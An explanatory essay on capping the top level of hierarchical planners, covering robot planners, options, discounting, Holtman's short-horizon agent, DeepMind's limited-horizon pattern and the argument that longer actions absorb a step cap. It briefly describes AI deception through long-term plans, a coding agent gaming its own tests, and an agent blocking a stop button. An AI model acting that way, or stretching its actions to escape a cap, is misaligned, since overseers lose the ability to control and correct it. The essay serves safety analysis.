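# Horizon caps on the top level of a planning hierarchy

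## How a planning hierarchy works and why its top level might be capped

A hierarchical planner decides what to do at more than one level of detail. The top level chooses a few large steps, and lower levels work out the many small steps each one requires. Sutton, Precup and Singh (1999), in *Between MDPs and semi-MDPs*, give the example of a traveler who first decides whether to visit a distant city, then chooses between flying and driving, and eventually contracts particular muscles to pick up a telephone and call a taxi. Planning the whole journey one muscle contraction at a time would be infeasible.

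The smallest actions in a planning hierarchy are its base steps, such as a motor command for a robot or a single tool call for a software agent. An abstract action is a higher-level choice carried out by a sequence of lower-level actions. Its duration is the number of base steps, or the elapsed time, it takes. The top level is the planner that chooses among the most abstract actions.

An agent's planning horizon is how far ahead it looks when it decides. The section *Planning Horizon* of the textbook *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents* sorts agents by how many stages they consider. A finite-horizon planner looks ahead a fixed number of stages, like a doctor who has time for one test and then one treatment. An indefinite-horizon planner looks ahead a finite number of stages that isn't fixed in advance, like a robot that must reach a location without knowing how many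 steps it will take. An infinite-horizon planner plans to go on forever, like the module that keeps a legged robot upright. The textbook uses "myopic" only for an agent that looks one step ahead, though safety researchers use the word for short horizons generally. A horizon cap deliberately makes an agent a finite-horizon planner. It is less obvious what such a cap means in a hierarchy, because one stage at the top may cover many at the bottom.

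### A two-level planner, step by step

Planning of this kind needs a world model, which predicts the state that would follow from a given state and candidate action. The agent can then try out actions in simulation before committing to any. In recent robot planners, the state is a latent state, a list of numbers that a neural network produces by compressing a camera image. The planner predicts and compares these lists instead of the images themselves.

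*Hierarchical Planning with Latent World Models* (2026), by researchers at Meta, New York University, Mila and Brown University, presents a planner named HWM with two world models. The lower one predicts the effect of base actions. The higher one predicts the effect of a macro-action, which is HWM's version of an abstract action. Another network produces each macro-action by compressing a chunk of base actions into a short numerical code. The researchers trained the higher model on recorded robot trajectories. They picked waypoints along each trajectory, compressed the actions between neighboring waypoints into a macro-action, and trained the model to predict the next waypoint.

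Suppose the robot has to put a cup somewhere, and its only instruction is a picture of the cup in its final place. The planner then runs this loop:

1. It encodes the current camera image and the goal picture as latent states.
2. The top level searches for a sequence of macro-actions whose predicted final state lies as close as possible to the goal. On the robot arm it samples many candidate sequences, keeps the ones that score best, and samples again around those.
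3. The state that the higher model predicts after the first macro-action becomes the subgoal.
4. The lower level searches, with its own world model, for a short sequence of base actions whose predicted end state lies close to the subgoal.
5. The robot executes the first part of that sequence, takes a new image, and goes back to step 1.

The return to step 1 is replanning, and control engineers call the whole scheme model predictive control. Most of the top-level plan never happens as planned, because the lower level receives only the first subgoal and the next round replaces the rest. The later subgoals help check that the first leads somewhere useful. HWM also shortens its top-level plan over successive rounds. So the number of macro-actions in the plan at any one moment can differ a good deal from the number of top-level choices the robot makes over the whole task.

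A flat planner, which searches over base actions directly, has trouble planning far ahead for two reasons. The number of possible action sequences grows exponentially with their length, and prediction errors accumulate because each prediction starts from the output of the last. To predict two seconds ahead, HWM's lower model needs up to 16 predictions in a row, while the higher model needs one. On held-out robot recordings, the lower model was more accurate up to about one second ahead, and the higher model was more accurate beyond about a second and a half. A flat planner also fails at some tasks even at short range, because the robot must first move away from the goal (down to the cup, for example) to reach it.

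In 50 trials per object on a real robot arm, HWM moved a cup into place 70% of the time and a box 60% of the time. The flat planner, which had the same architecture and training data as HWM's lower level, failed every trial. In a simulated task, the agent had to push a T-shaped block into position. When start and goal were 25 time steps apart, it succeeded 89% of the time with the hierarchy and 84% without it. At 75 steps apart, the rates were 61% and 17%. Success still fell with distance for every method in the comparison, so hierarchy extends how far ahead a planner can usefully look but doesn't remove the difficulty of looking further.

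Zhang, Terver and colleagues (2026), in *H-JEPA*, trained hierarchies of up to four levels that pass subgoals down in the same way. Each level has its own latent space, and in some environments the higher levels lose fast-changing detail and keep what changes slowly. In a maze task with a simulated four-legged "ant", the higher levels progressively lose the position of the legs but keep the ant's place in the maze. Success on that task was 18% for the flat planner, 39% with two levels, 73% with three and 63% with four. The drop at four levels may be noise, since the error bars on that figure are wide, but the fourth level clearly did not add much. Three levels did badly on the block-pushing task, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to short recordings that left too little training data for the upper levels.

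These planners treat the duration of a large step differently, which matters for a cap on the number of large steps. HWM does not fix the duration of its macro-actions. For the robot arm, the researchers drew three waypoints from stretches of up to four seconds and placed the middle one at random, so one macro-action might cover a brief movement or most of the stretch. Zhang and colleagues instead use a fixed stride of two, meaning that each step covers two steps at the level below. A step at level three therefore covers four steps at level one, and a five-step plan at level three covers twenty. *Hierarchical World Models with Implicit Dynamics* (2026) describes the same loop as a search for subgoals followed by a search for the actions that reach them, and it sets a maximum number of environment steps between consecutive subgoals. *Mind the Gap* (2026) shows that a designer can add the top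 level afterwards by training a new high-level model on top of an existing flat planner whose weights stay frozen.

### Options, and why their timing makes a process "semi-Markov"

The standard mathematical account of abstract actions is older than any of these systems. Sutton and colleagues worked in reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which a program learns to act from numerical rewards, and they called an abstract action an option. An option has three parts:

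- an initiation set, the states in which the agent may start the option;
- a policy, a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state while the option runs;
- a termination condition, which gives for each state the probability that the option stops there.

Their example is an option named open-the-door. The agent may start it only where there is a door, its policy reaches for the knob, grasps it and turns it, and it ends when the agent recognizes that the door is open. The definition doesn't fix the number of steps, so the same option can take longer on a stiff door than on a loose one. A single base action also counts as an option, one that always stops after one step. An option's policy may select other options, which is how a hierarchy gets more than two levels.

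An option can also have a timeout, which ends it after a set time even if it has not reached any particular state. A stopping rule based only on the current state can't take into account how long the option has been running, so Sutton and colleagues extend the definition slightly to allow rules that depend on everything that has happened since the option began.

A process is Markov when the present state contains all the information that bears on what comes next. The usual model in reinforcement learning, the Markov decision process, has this property at every time step. The agent observes a state and takes one action, and one step later it gets a reward and a new state, with probabilities that depend only on the previous state and action. With options, the property can fail while an option is running. When a robot is halfway across a room, the state of the room doesn't determine what the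 robot will do next, since it could be heading for the door or going to fetch a chair. An observer would also have to know which option is running. Once the option ends and the agent is about to choose another, the state is sufficient again. A process that has the Markov property at these moments of choice, but not necessarily between them, and in which the time between choices varies, is called a semi-Markov decision process.

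Klissarov, Bagaria and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering Temporal Structure*, a survey of hierarchical reinforcement learning, write the dynamics of such a process as p(s′, τ | s, o), the probability that option o, started in state s, ends in state s′ after τ base steps. The agent is uncertain about both how long an option will take and where it will end. They also note that hundreds of base steps may shrink to a handful of decisions over options. This description assumes that the agent lets each option run to its end. An agent that replans midway, as HWM does, in effect interrupts its options, and Sutton and colleagues showed that interruption can produce better results than following the original plan.

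### Discounting

A planner that works from rewards needs a way to compare a reward now with a reward later, usually a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. The next reward counts in full, the one after it is multiplied by γ, the one after that by γ², and so on. These weights add up to 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1−γ), which people often use as the agent's rough horizon. With γ = 0.99 the sum is 100, so a steady reward that continues forever is worth as much as 100 steps of that reward undiscounted.

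The 100-step horizon is only approximate, because discounting reduces a reward's weight gradually. A reward 100 steps away still carries about 37% of its full weight, and the weight drops below 1% only after about 460 steps, so a large enough reward in the distant future can still affect the agent's choices. A planner that stops searching after 100 steps would miss such a reward unless the score it gives the last state accounts for later rewards.

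Discounting also applies to options, and it depends on the number of base steps rather than the number of top-level decisions. If an option takes τ base steps, the agent multiplies the value of everything after it by γ^τ. At γ = 0.99, an option of 50 base steps cuts the weight of what follows to about 61%, exactly as 50 separate base actions would.

### The case for looking less far ahead

An AI agent with a slightly wrong goal is more worrying if it can work toward that goal over a long period. It could then acquire resources it has no immediate use for, or behave well until good behavior stops being useful to it. *The looming shadow of deception*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, says that non-obvious deception usually takes foresight and long-term planning, so an agent without them would seem unable to deceive in that way. It adds that a fixed time limit should help, but concedes that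 nobody has any idea how to estimate what the limit should be. This is a serious gap because a deceptive plan can fit within a limit that is too long, while a limit that is too short may leave the agent with little use.

*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (Holtman, 2021) defines the proposal precisely. Its agents choose actions in a planning world, a model of the future that the designer can make inaccurate on purpose, and then perform them in the real world. The short time horizon agent's planning world ends after N time steps, but the agent plans afresh over the next N steps at each real step and may do so indefinitely. With N = 100, for example, an agent at step 1,000 looks as far as step 1,100. A timer that stops an agent after a set number of steps is a separate mechanism, which Holtman adds to a different agent later in the paper.

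He claims three benefits for the short horizon:

- The agent will never start a long-term plan in which it invests in new capabilities that pay off only after more than N steps. People who oversee the agent then have an easier time interpreting its actions and foreseeing bad outcomes.
- Designers have an easier time writing a safe enough reward function, since a mistaken attitude to events that can happen only in the far future has no immediate consequences for safety.
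- If humans and the agent ever came to an all-out fight, the humans could exploit its short-sightedness.

The claim about investment is probably the most important, but it covers only capabilities whose benefits all come after N steps. A capability that becomes useful within N steps still attracts the agent, and may stay useful to it long afterwards. The benefit for reward design is also limited, because errors about the near future matter as much as before. In *Graphical World Models, Counterfactuals and Machine Learning*, a blog post that presents the same agent, Holtman calls the safety features available from myopia "somewhat underwhelming" and promises more interesting ones in later posts.

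*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), Google DeepMind's safety plan, lists a limited planning horizon among its "safer design patterns", which are choices that help with safety but cannot ensure it alone. The concern is specification gaming, where an agent earns high reward in a way its designers did not want. For example, a coding agent might write tests and then write code to pass them. If training rewards the whole sequence, the agent has a reason to write tests that are easy to exploit. That reason disappears if no training update for the test-writing depends on how the later code scores. A short horizon can thus prevent an elaborate exploit even when no overseer would have noticed it.

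Shah and colleagues weigh this against a loss of performance. A naive version could produce agents that can't plan for the long term, which would rule out many of the uses people want them for. As a remedy, they discuss approval feedback, in which a trusted overseer rewards steps that look like good reasoning and planning, so the foresight comes from the overseer's judgment. In the coding case, the overseer gives a weak test a low score simply because it does not look useful. They cite experiments by Farquhar and colleagues in which combining limited optimization with approval feedback avoided multi-step exploits by language-model agents, including in the coding case. They also warn that a very powerful agent could still exploit the overseer's approval. As of April 2025, when they wrote, most of the limited-optimization methods they review had not been tested in frontier systems, with this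 combination the notable exception.

DeepMind's plan shortens the stretch of outcomes that training rewards, whereas Holtman's N limits how far the planner searches when it runs. In a hierarchical agent, the natural place for a limit like Holtman's is the top level, because the lower levels already plan only as far as the next subgoal or so, and any explicit long-range plans would be at the top. A cap there would leave the agent's detailed skills alone. It would also apply to steps that people have some chance of reading. Klissarov and colleagues note that a robot's plan is much easier to follow as "reach the stairs" and "descend to the first floor" than as forces at its joints.

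The appeal of the idea depends on a small number of large steps adding up to a limited stretch of time. A commenter on Holtman's post objected that planning in human brains has no special single time step. The question is whether limiting the number of top-level steps, the search depth or the elapsed time also limits how far a hierarchical agent's activity extends into the world and the future.

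## What a cap counts and what "reach" can mean

An instruction such as "no more than five steps" could limit several different quantities in a hierarchical agent:

- the search depth, which is how many steps ahead the planner simulates before it scores the result;
- the number of abstract actions the top level carries out in a whole run;
- the number of levels in the hierarchy;
- the time on a clock between the start of the run and its forced end.

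A step cap limits the number of abstract actions at the top level, during either planning or execution. A cap on planning limits how many abstract actions one plan may contain, which limits the top level's search depth. A cap on execution limits how many abstract actions the agent may carry out before it has to stop.

Researchers who build agents from language models also use "horizon" for other quantities. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers, defines a task's horizon as the number of sequential decisions or actions the task requires. A cap on the agent doesn't change that number. If a task requires twenty decisions and the agent may take only five steps, the agent either fails or packs several decisions into each step. A model's widely reported "time horizon" is the length of task, measured by how long a person would need, that the model completes with a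 set reliability, such as 50%. An agent might finish a day's human work in a few minutes, so this figure doesn't measure how long the agent runs.

It also matters when the count resets. Chen and colleagues distinguish an episode, which is one complete attempt at a task, from a session, which is one continuous period of interaction. An episode can continue through several sessions if the system saves its state, so a cap of five steps per session allows five more steps on the same task every time someone opens a new session. Retries raise a similar problem because the harness, the software around the model that runs its control loop, often repeats failed steps automatically. If it repeats a failed negotiation three times without counting the retries, the log shows one step even though the supplier has been through four negotiations.

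### Foresight, operating time and lasting effect

"Reach" is just as ambiguous, since it can mean foresight, operating time or lasting effect. Foresight is how far into the future consequences can influence the agent's present choice. *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents* illustrates it with a dog, which will run toward its owner for a reward but plausibly doesn't act for anything months away, whereas a person will work hard now for a holiday next year. Operating time is how long the agent, or anything it has set running, keeps acting. Lasting effect is how long the results of its actions persist after it has stopped.

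Suppose for the moment that every top-level step has a known maximum length, L. The table gives what each cap would then bound.

| Cap | Foresight | Operating time | Lasting effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search depth of D steps | D × L, if the score ignores everything later | No limit if the agent may replan | No limit |
| Step cap of K on execution | No limit | K × L, if nothing the agent starts outlives its step | No limit |
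| Maximum number of levels | No limit alone; helps to set L | No limit alone; helps to set L | No limit |
| Clock limit of T | No limit | T, if everything the agent started stops too | No limit |

A cap on levels has no effect unless another cap limits the number of steps. With a fixed stride, each extra level multiplies the length of a top-level step, so going from three levels to two in the hierarchies of Zhang and colleagues would halve what a five-step plan covers. Without a cap on steps, the planner could cover the same span by taking more of them. If the stride can vary, a cap on levels does little even when the number of steps is capped.

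A step cap on execution doesn't limit foresight, because an agent that will stop after five steps can still choose those steps for what they will cause ten years later. People do this when they write a will. None of the caps limits lasting effects either, even if every step had a known length, because each cap restricts only what the agent does or considers, and the results can continue beyond the period in which it acts or the period it considers.

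### A purchasing agent with five steps

Suppose a company gives a software agent the job of buying its cardboard boxes as cheaply as possible. The top level may carry out five steps: survey suppliers (5 working days), choose one (1), negotiate (10), take delivery (20) and review (4). The whole run takes eight weeks. At the end of the negotiation, the agent signs a three-year contract.

The operating time is eight weeks, but the effect lasts almost three years because the company must keep buying boxes after the agent finishes its review.

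The agent simulated five steps in either case, but its foresight depends on how it scored the offers. If it compared only the costs before the end of the review, its foresight at the start was eight weeks, and it would sign a contract with a cheap first delivery and a steep price rise in the second year. If its score for the final state included an estimate of the contract's full cost, its foresight was about three years.

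The short-sighted version binds the company for just as long but ignores the second and third years. Holtman sees a benefit for reward design in limiting foresight, because mistaken attitudes to the far future stop mattering. But correct attitudes stop mattering too, so the agent loses its reason to avoid distant harm along with its reason to scheme for a distant payoff.

If the agent also installs a small program that orders more boxes whenever stock runs low, the top level still carries out five steps and stops after eight weeks. But the program keeps placing orders, so the operating time now lasts as long as the program does. The contract is different because it doesn't place any orders itself, and people at the two companies decide from day to day how to carry it out. A human contractor whom the agent hired to follow its written instructions for three years would be hard to classify.

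### Five steps ahead, for ever

A cap on planning leaves operating time open whenever the agent may replan without limit. Holtman's short time horizon agent works this way.

Suppose the purchasing agent has a search depth of five and no step cap on execution. It plans five steps, carries out the first, and plans again:

1. At the start, its plan runs from the survey to the review.
2. After the survey, the plan has room for one more step at the end, so it runs from the choice of a supplier to a second survey.
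3. After the choice, it runs from the negotiation to a second choice.

Each time the agent completes a step, the end of the plan moves forward by one step, so the agent never reaches it. At eight weeks per round, the agent completes about six and a half rounds of purchasing a year for as long as the company leaves it switched on. A cap of five steps on execution would instead leave the agent with four steps after the survey, then three, and eventually none.

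An agent of the first kind may pass up investments that pay off only after its five steps, but its short plans can still add up to a long course of action. Suppose switching suppliers has a cost, so renewing with the present one is always slightly cheaper within the current round. The agent renews every time, and after some years the company depends completely on one supplier. The agent never planned this, and an overseer who read all its plans would find only a few weeks of ordinary purchasing in each.

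The agent to which Holtman adds a timer is the reverse case. When its time runs out, it performs a "null" action at every step from then on. Its planning world, however, doesn't contain the timer. The agent plans as though it would go on acting for ever, and its planning horizon is infinite. Holtman left the timer out on purpose, since an agent that doesn't expect the stop to affect it has no direct incentive to prevent the stop. (Indirect incentives remain. An agent that plans to coerce people might first block their access to the stop button, because the threat would then work better.)

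A purchasing agent built this way, with an eight-week limit, could sign the contract to gain savings in year three and then stop on schedule. Doing nothing from week nine onward wouldn't cancel the contract. Holtman mentions that a more advanced design might follow a prepared shutdown policy instead of the null action. For this agent, such a policy could at least hand the contract to a named person.

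### How many actions is one signature?

All of this assumes we can tell where one step ends and the next begins. Philosophers have long disagreed about how to count actions, and their disagreement is relevant to what a step counter should count.

Joel Feinberg used the term "accordion effect" for the way a description of an action can stretch to include its consequences. *What is the accordion effect?* (Fockner, 2013) retells his example, in which Peter opens a door and startles Paul, who has a heart attack and dies. One can say that Peter's opening the door caused the death, that his startling Paul caused it, or that Peter killed Paul. Similarly, the purchasing agent sent a message accepting the supplier's terms, and by doing so signed a contract, committed the company for three years and, let us say, put a rival supplier out of business. Anyone counting steps has to decide whether the agent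 did one thing or four.

Fink (2011), in *Are all Actions Movements of the Agent's Body?*, presents Feinberg's view that an agent who does one thing by doing another performs separate actions. Feinberg distinguishes causally simple actions, such as moving a finger, from causally complex ones, such as opening a door, which a person can do only by doing something else first. The simple action causes the complex one. Fine, in *Acts and Embodiment*, also defends a pluralist view, on which a shooting and a killing are not the same act.

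If a counter followed these views, a single message with enough noteworthy consequences could use up most of a cap of five, and nobody would know the total until those consequences had occurred.

Donald Davidson replied in his essay "Agency" (1971) that there is only one action here, under several descriptions. In his example, a queen kills a king by moving her hand so that poison pours into his ear. Once she has moved her hand, she has nothing left to do, and the poison kills him. Davidson held that people only ever move their bodies, and "the rest is up to nature."

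Fink also argues against the rival view. Moving an arm causes a door to swing open. If moving the arm also caused a second action, opening the door, which then caused the swing, the arm movement would cause the same swing twice, once directly and once through the second action. It is simpler to say that moving the arm was opening the door.

Davidson's way of counting suits an engineer better because the total doesn't change when someone redescribes what happened. For a software agent, the nearest thing to a bodily movement is a base step such as a tool call, so the acceptance message counts as one action, whatever follows from it. A message that corrects a spelling mistake and a message that ruins a competitor also count as one each. A cap on actions counted this way therefore limits how many steps the agent takes, but not the size of their consequences.

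His argument also doesn't support counting top-level steps. It identifies a movement with bringing about its consequences, but not a ten-day negotiation with any one of its hundreds of messages. A negotiation is a group of actions, and the number of groups depends on who does the grouping. A designer, or the agent itself if it can define its own abstract actions, could merge "choose", "negotiate" and "take delivery" into a single step named "procure", reducing the five steps to three without changing the agent's behavior. The objection that longer steps can absorb a cap arises from this freedom to regroup actions.

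Ordinary verbs don't help fix the groups. Fockner explains that Feinberg's accordion requires a fitting causal verb. English has "kill" for causing a death but no such verb for causing an accident, so we can't say that a driver who runs a stop light and causes one has "accidented" anyone. The philosopher Michael Bratman found this dependence on vocabulary artificial, and it would be a poor basis for a safety limit. If a company caps its agent at five actions and names them with everyday verbs, "buy" and "manage" will each cover far more than "send".

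Even the lowest level is open to dispute. Fink reports an objection by James Montmarquet that bodily movements can't be the most basic actions, because to raise an arm a person must first bring about events in nerves and muscles. Fink replies that the objection confuses moving one's arm, which means causing it to move, with the arm's motion, which is the result. A software designer can avoid this debate by defining a tool call as the lowest unit, but then has to keep tool calls small, because a tool that runs arbitrary scripts lets the agent take many actions in one call.

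Davidson's account also separates what an agent did from what it meant to do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Action* gives his example of someone who flips a switch, turns on the light and, without knowing it, alerts a burglar. All three descriptions fit one action, but only the first two describe something the person did intentionally. The person did not foresee alerting the burglar, but it was still an effect of the action.

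### When does a step end?

Counting actions doesn't settle when they happen. Judith Jarvis Thomson set out the best-known version of this problem in "The Time of a Killing" (1971). If the queen poisons the king and he dies in hospital three days later, when did she kill him?

*Events, Processes, and the Time of a Killing* sets out the two main answers to when the killing happened. Davidson holds that the killing is the same action as the pouring. If so, it ended when the queen put down the poison, and she killed the king three days before he died. The other answer, which the paper associates with Thomson, is that the killing lasted from the pouring to the king's death. But then, if the queen died a minute after the pouring, she would have gone on killing the king for nearly three days after her own death.

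Engineers face the same choice whenever they write the termination condition of an option. The step "take delivery" could stop when the agent has placed and paid for the order, perhaps after an hour, or when the boxes arrive twenty working days later, although the agent does the same work in both cases.

With the later ending, the two measures of duration also differ, and a step's duration can overstate how long the agent acts. The step lasts twenty working days but may contain only a dozen tool calls, because the agent spends most of the time waiting. If the company switches the agent off while the boxes are at sea, the step still ends when they arrive.

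Bennett (1973), in *Shooting, Killing, and Dying*, offers a way to keep Davidson's view that there is a single action without implying that the killing happened before the death. Suppose A shoots B at dawn and B dies at dusk. A's single action took place at dawn and became a killing at dusk. Bennett distinguishes an action's immediate characteristics from its delayed ones. Someone gave birth to the composer of *Parsifal* in 1813, but no one could have described the birth that way until about 1880, when Wagner composed the opera. Courts treat actions similarly when they change a charge of assault to homicide after the victim dies.

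This is fairly encouraging for a step counter, because the counter can record an action as soon as it ends, without waiting for the consequences. Judging the action is harder. The contract may turn out to be the purchase that bankrupted the company in its second year, and the agent can't find that out when it reviews the contract in week eight. A cap on the number of harmful or irreversible actions would therefore have to rely on predictions.

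*Events, Processes, and the Time of a Killing* proposes treating a killing as a process that can change as it goes along, like baking a cake. The baker mixes the ingredients and puts the tin in the oven, where the cake bakes for another forty minutes. The baking is one process with an early phase in which the baker acts and a later phase in which he doesn't. Likewise, the queen *was killing* the king before he died, but her part ended when she finished pouring.

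This is probably the most useful of the three accounts for measuring reach, since it gives each step two end times, one for the agent's own part and one for the whole process. For "take delivery", those would be one hour and twenty working days. The program that reorders boxes is harder to classify. Once the agent has stopped, it resembles the oven in being a process that somebody started and left, but it also decides when to place an order. That is why the definition of operating time includes anything the agent has set running that goes on acting, even though a strict reading of Davidson would leave the program to "nature".

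How precisely anyone can time a step depends on how its designer defined it. *When Did the Killing Occur?*, an article on Davidson, argues that killings have a time and place but that nobody can locate them as exactly as shootings. The same is true of steps defined by their outcome. Someone reading a log can date an acceptance message to the millisecond, but can only place "secure a reliable supplier" sometime in the spring.

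A process may also never finish, as when an agent negotiates a contract that nobody ever signs. If the counter adds a step only on completion, an agent stuck in its third step stays at two and never reaches its cap. A counter that adds each step when it starts avoids this, but under a cap of five, the fifth step can still go on for years unless something else ends it.

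## The argument that longer actions absorb a cap on steps

A cap on the number of steps doesn't limit their length, so an agent allowed only five steps can take longer ones. A fifth step that goes on for years is one example. Five steps of two hours take 10 hours and five steps of 30 days take 150 days, but a step counter shows five in both cases.

The full argument runs as follows:

1. A step cap counts decisions at the top level.
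2. The time those decisions cover is the sum of the durations of the chosen actions.
3. Nothing in the definition of an abstract action sets a maximum duration.
4. Something (the designer, the training process or the planner itself) can choose longer actions.
5. So a step cap limits neither the agent's operating time nor its foresight.

These premises show that longer actions can absorb a cap, so the cap by itself is not a guarantee. They don't show that this will happen in a given agent, because that depends on which actions the agent has and what it gains from choosing the long ones.

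### Counting decisions and adding durations

A step cap counts decisions, almost by definition, but its effect depends on what triggers a count. The robot planner HWM replans after executing only the first part of its plan, so its top level may make several decisions on the way to a single subgoal. If each of those decisions counted toward a cap on execution, one long action would use up as much of the cap as several short ones. Longer actions would then get around the cap only if the agent stopped replanning at the top level and let each action run to its end.

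The durations of the actions add up to the elapsed time only when the actions follow one another without gaps. Five 30-day negotiations held at the same time take 30 days, although the agent does 150 days' worth of negotiating. If the negotiations are consecutive and a manager takes a week to approve each of the four transitions, they take 178 days. In both cases, a cap on steps doesn't limit the elapsed time if even one action can be of unlimited length.

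Foresight depends on the duration that the planner predicts and on how it discounts rewards. Suppose an agent's base steps last an hour and it discounts each one by 0.99. A reward 150 days away then has less than a quadrillionth of its full weight, however the agent groups the hours into actions. Longer actions can't extend this agent's foresight much, because of the discount rather than the cap. If the designer instead applied the same 0.99 once per top-level decision, a reward after five 30-day actions would keep about 95% of its weight.

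### Actions with no maximum length

An option may never end, because its termination condition can set the probability of stopping to zero in every state the agent visits.

Less extreme stopping rules can also leave a step's duration unbounded. Suppose an agent's step is "negotiate until the supplier agrees", and that 90% of suppliers agree within a week while 10% never answer. The expected duration is infinite, even though most negotiations are short. If the agent has to complete five such steps with unrelated suppliers, the chance that all five end is 0.9⁵, or about 59%. In the other 41% of runs, the agent gets stuck on one of the steps.

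A step cap works better when every action is sure to end eventually. If a negotiation has a 5% chance of ending on any given day, it lasts 20 days on average, and five in a row last 100. The cap then limits the expected operating time. It still sets no maximum, since nearly 5% of these negotiations last more than 60 days.

The general definition of an abstract action sets no maximum length, but some planners that use it do, including the fixed-stride hierarchies of Zhang and colleagues and the planner in *Hierarchical World Models with Implicit Dynamics*. The absorption argument doesn't apply to these planners, because five actions can cover only five times the maximum length. Anyone who proposes a step cap therefore needs to say whether the agent's actions have a maximum length.

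### Three steps, a million moves

Even when every step is certain to end, a fixed number of steps can cover an enormous amount of activity. The Tower of Hanoi is a puzzle with three pegs and a stack of disks of different sizes, with the largest at the bottom. The player has to move the stack to another peg, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. For any stack of two or more disks, this plan works:

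1. Move all the disks except the largest to the spare peg.
2. Move the largest disk to the target peg.
3. Move the other disks from the spare peg to the target peg.

Moving the smaller disks is the same puzzle with one fewer disk, so the player can reuse the plan repeatedly, down to a single disk. If M(n) is the number of moves for n disks, then M(n) = 2M(n−1) + 1, with M(1) = 1, which gives M(n) = 2ⁿ − 1. Three disks take 7 moves, 10 disks take 1,023 and 20 disks take 1,048,575. At one move per second, the player needs about 17 minutes for 10 disks and 12 days for 20. The top-level plan has three steps in both cases, and its middle step takes one second.

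The puzzle also illustrates foresight. To finish in the fewest moves, the player must start by moving the smallest disk to the target peg if the number of disks is odd and to the spare peg if it is even. With 20 disks, a goal more than a million moves away determines the first move. The player needs to know only that the 19 smaller disks can be moved and where they will end up, and doesn't have to imagine the moves in between.

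Capping the number of levels doesn't limit the player, even though each extra disk adds a level to the plan, because a simple loop also solves the puzzle: move the smallest disk one peg along in a fixed direction, make the only legal move that doesn't involve the smallest disk, and repeat. A programmer can put this loop inside one abstract action named "solve". The plan then needs only two levels and one top-level step for a stack of any height.

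A general formula gives the most that a capped plan can unfold into. Suppose there are m levels above the base steps, and each action at level i unfolds into at most bᵢ steps at the level below. Then K steps at the top unfold into at most

K × bₘ × bₘ₋₁ × … × b₁

base steps. For example, suppose an agent plans in weeks, breaks each week into days, the days into hours, the hours into minutes and the minutes into seconds. Five steps at the top then unfold into 5 × 7 × 24 × 60 × 60 = 3,024,000 base steps of one second each. Doubling each of the four lower factors would multiply the total by 16 without adding a single top-level step.

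The product is an upper bound, and the actual number can be much smaller. In the Tower of Hanoi, each action unfolds into at most three others, so the upper bound for 10 disks is 3⁹ = 19,683 moves. The actual number is 1,023, because one of the three actions, moving the largest disk, doesn't unfold any further.

A step cap fixes K but doesn't limit the other factors in the product, and if any of them has no maximum, the product has none either. Limiting all of them would limit the number of base steps, but it would limit the total time only if each base step also had a maximum duration. A single tool call that waits for someone to reply to an email could take a month.

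### What would make an agent take longer steps?

Longer actions can absorb a cap on steps even when no one means to defeat it. If customers want a product to do more in its five steps, the obvious fix is to make each step bigger. Training can have the same effect without anyone choosing it, because an agent rewarded only for finishing the job within five steps will earn more when each step accomplishes more. A planner with a fixed menu of actions can pick the longest ones, and one that writes its own instructions for the lower levels isn't limited to a menu. It can write "find us a supplier and keep the warehouse stocked" instead of "ask for a quote".

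A cap can also give a planner a new reason to prefer long actions. Suppose an agent can do a two-hour job that earns €20 or a 30-day job that earns €1,000, and can repeat either one. If it works around the clock, it would earn €7,200 from short jobs in the time one long job takes. But a planner that looks five steps ahead and simply adds up the money will choose the long job, because five long jobs earn €5,000 and five short ones earn €100.

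If the cap applies only to planning, and the agent can replan without limit, this choice is a mistake that costs the agent's owner €6,200 a month. If the cap applies to execution, the choice is correct from the agent's point of view, because it will get only five jobs and should take the ones that pay most per job. An execution cap therefore gives a competent agent a stronger reason to take longer actions, provided it has no other reason to finish quickly.

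The abilities of the lower levels also limit absorption. When several decisions are merged into one step, some lower level has to make them, and it may not be able to. A purchasing agent can replace "choose", "negotiate" and "take delivery" with "procure" only if its lower levels can run a whole negotiation without further direction. HWM's higher level learned from stretches of at most four seconds, so a plan of five macro-actions covers less than 20 seconds. It could not respond to a step cap by planning a month-long action, because it has never learned one.

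Longer steps also give the top level fewer chances to correct mistakes. If a problem arises at a random moment, the top level makes its next decision half a step later, on average. That delay is one hour with two-hour steps and 15 days with 30-day steps. It hardly matters in the Tower of Hanoi, where every move does what the player expects, but in a negotiation it could easily make the longer action not worth choosing.

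A cap may well limit how far ahead a weak agent can plan, because the agent's long actions are unreliable or don't exist. But the cap becomes less useful for safety as the agent's lower levels improve. The people who set it might not notice, because the top-level plans would still contain five steps.

### From weeks to years

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, has argued that a trained system might plan over longer periods than any it was trained on. He was answering someone who expected developers to train AI systems on tasks with quick feedback and then use them on tasks with much slower feedback. Christiano thought many ways of reasoning would carry over, for instance from 100 days to 10,000.

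One of his examples is a planner that has learned to abstract seconds into minutes, minutes into hours, and so on up to weeks. He found it "pretty plausible" that the same procedure could go on to abstract weeks into months and months into years. He compared this to working on a logarithmic scale, where the system only has to generalize from the numbers 1 to 10 to 11, 12 and 13. Each new level covers a multiple of the previous level's time but uses the same skill.

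For a capped planner, this would mean five top-level steps cover five weeks at first, five months after it adds one level, and five years after it adds another. Christiano wasn't discussing step caps, but his argument supports the claim that a planner can find longer actions by itself, without the designer supplying them or the training tasks including them.

A step cap has different effects on his other examples. One is a system that predicts a short way ahead and applies the same predictor repeatedly to look further. A cap on search depth blocks this directly, because looking further takes more steps. Another is deducing from general facts which actions are good over 100 or 10,000 days. That needn't involve simulating any steps, so capping them may do nothing. In a third, the system acquires money and other flexible influence now and uses a shorter-horizon policy from tomorrow. This doesn't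 require long steps either, only a planner that values being rich at the end of a short plan.

Christiano also argues that if developers train a model on longer and longer tasks, say 3 seconds, then 30 seconds, then 5 minutes, the ways of reasoning that don't carry over to longer tasks will gradually disappear. The training needed to make an agent useful on longer jobs would therefore also favor the kind of abstraction that absorbs a cap on steps.

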